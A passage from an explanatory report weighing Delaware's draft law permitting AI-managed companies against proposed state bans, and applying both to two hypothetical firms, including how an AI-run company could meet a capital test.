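The best argument for a law like Delaware's is that AI agents can already run companies behind a human signature. A company that discloses that an AI runs it, keeps complete records and has money in the bank is easier to supervise than one whose director approves everything without reading it. A trial limited to a few companies, which the state could close, would also produce evidence on open questions, such as whether the threat of fines affects how AI managers behave.

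But the companies that most need supervision have the least reason to join. An AIC's owner accepts a capital test, inspections and an embarrassing disclosure to every customer, none of which applies to an ordinary corporation that an AI agent runs in practice. The main attractions are extra protection from liability and exemptions from state rules, which will appeal most to firms that expect to need them. Arbel and colleagues likewise conclude that voluntary adoption will not be enough, and they discuss legal mandates.

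Opponents can also point out that permission is difficult to withdraw. Delaware's draft reserves the power to repeal the law for every AIC, but a legislature would hesitate to do so once thousands of suppliers and lenders depended on these companies. The draft also lets the committee agree with foreign regulators that Delaware will recognise entities authorised elsewhere. If Argentina adopted looser rules, such an agreement could bring companies into Delaware that its own committee would have rejected.

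A ban like the one in the Ohio and Missouri bills would avoid these problems. It would be simple to apply to a company that openly names an AI agent as its manager, but much harder to apply when no appointment exists. Lawmakers would have to decide how much a director may rely on an AI agent before the company becomes illegal, and a strict limit would cover many ordinary businesses that let software set prices and order stock. The internal affairs rule would also limit the effect of a single state's ban on companies formed elsewhere. A worldwide ban would need the agreement of governments that compete for registrations.

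The case for allowing AI managers is considerably stronger than the case for allowing companies with no human owner. A company with a human owner can still provide almost everything supporters hope to gain, including cheaper management and evidence about how agents behave. Requiring a human owner would mainly burden companies that cannot find anyone willing to take responsibility for them.

### What the proposals would mean for Company A and Company B

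Neither draft would force Company A to change. Delaware's draft is optional, and the Argentine label would apply only if the company needed no staff. As a Delaware corporation, Company A could apply to own an AIC, which would then keep much better records than Company A does.

Company B could not be an AIC, because an AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member. It also would not meet the Argentine definition of a company, which requires at least one person to form the company and contribute to it.

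If Company A's new AIC, rather than Company A itself, made the $200 million test purchase, the capital test would be a weak obstacle. An AIC with $1 million of its own cash could borrow the whole price. Its assets would then be $201 million, which is more than its $200 million of liabilities plus the $100,000 minimum. It would pass the numerical conditions, although a fall of half a per cent in the value of the competitor's shares would make it fail them. Only the vaguer requirement to have enough capital for its kind of business might stop it.

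Other parts of the draft would matter more. The AIC could not buy shares from human shareholders during the trial, because its counterparties have to be entities. The purchase would also have to fall within its stated purpose and approved application. The committee could therefore refuse the application long before any seller received an offer, if it noticed that a purpose such as "acquiring and operating businesses" would allow the purchase. Federal merger review would still apply, with Company A's shareholder as the ultimate parent.
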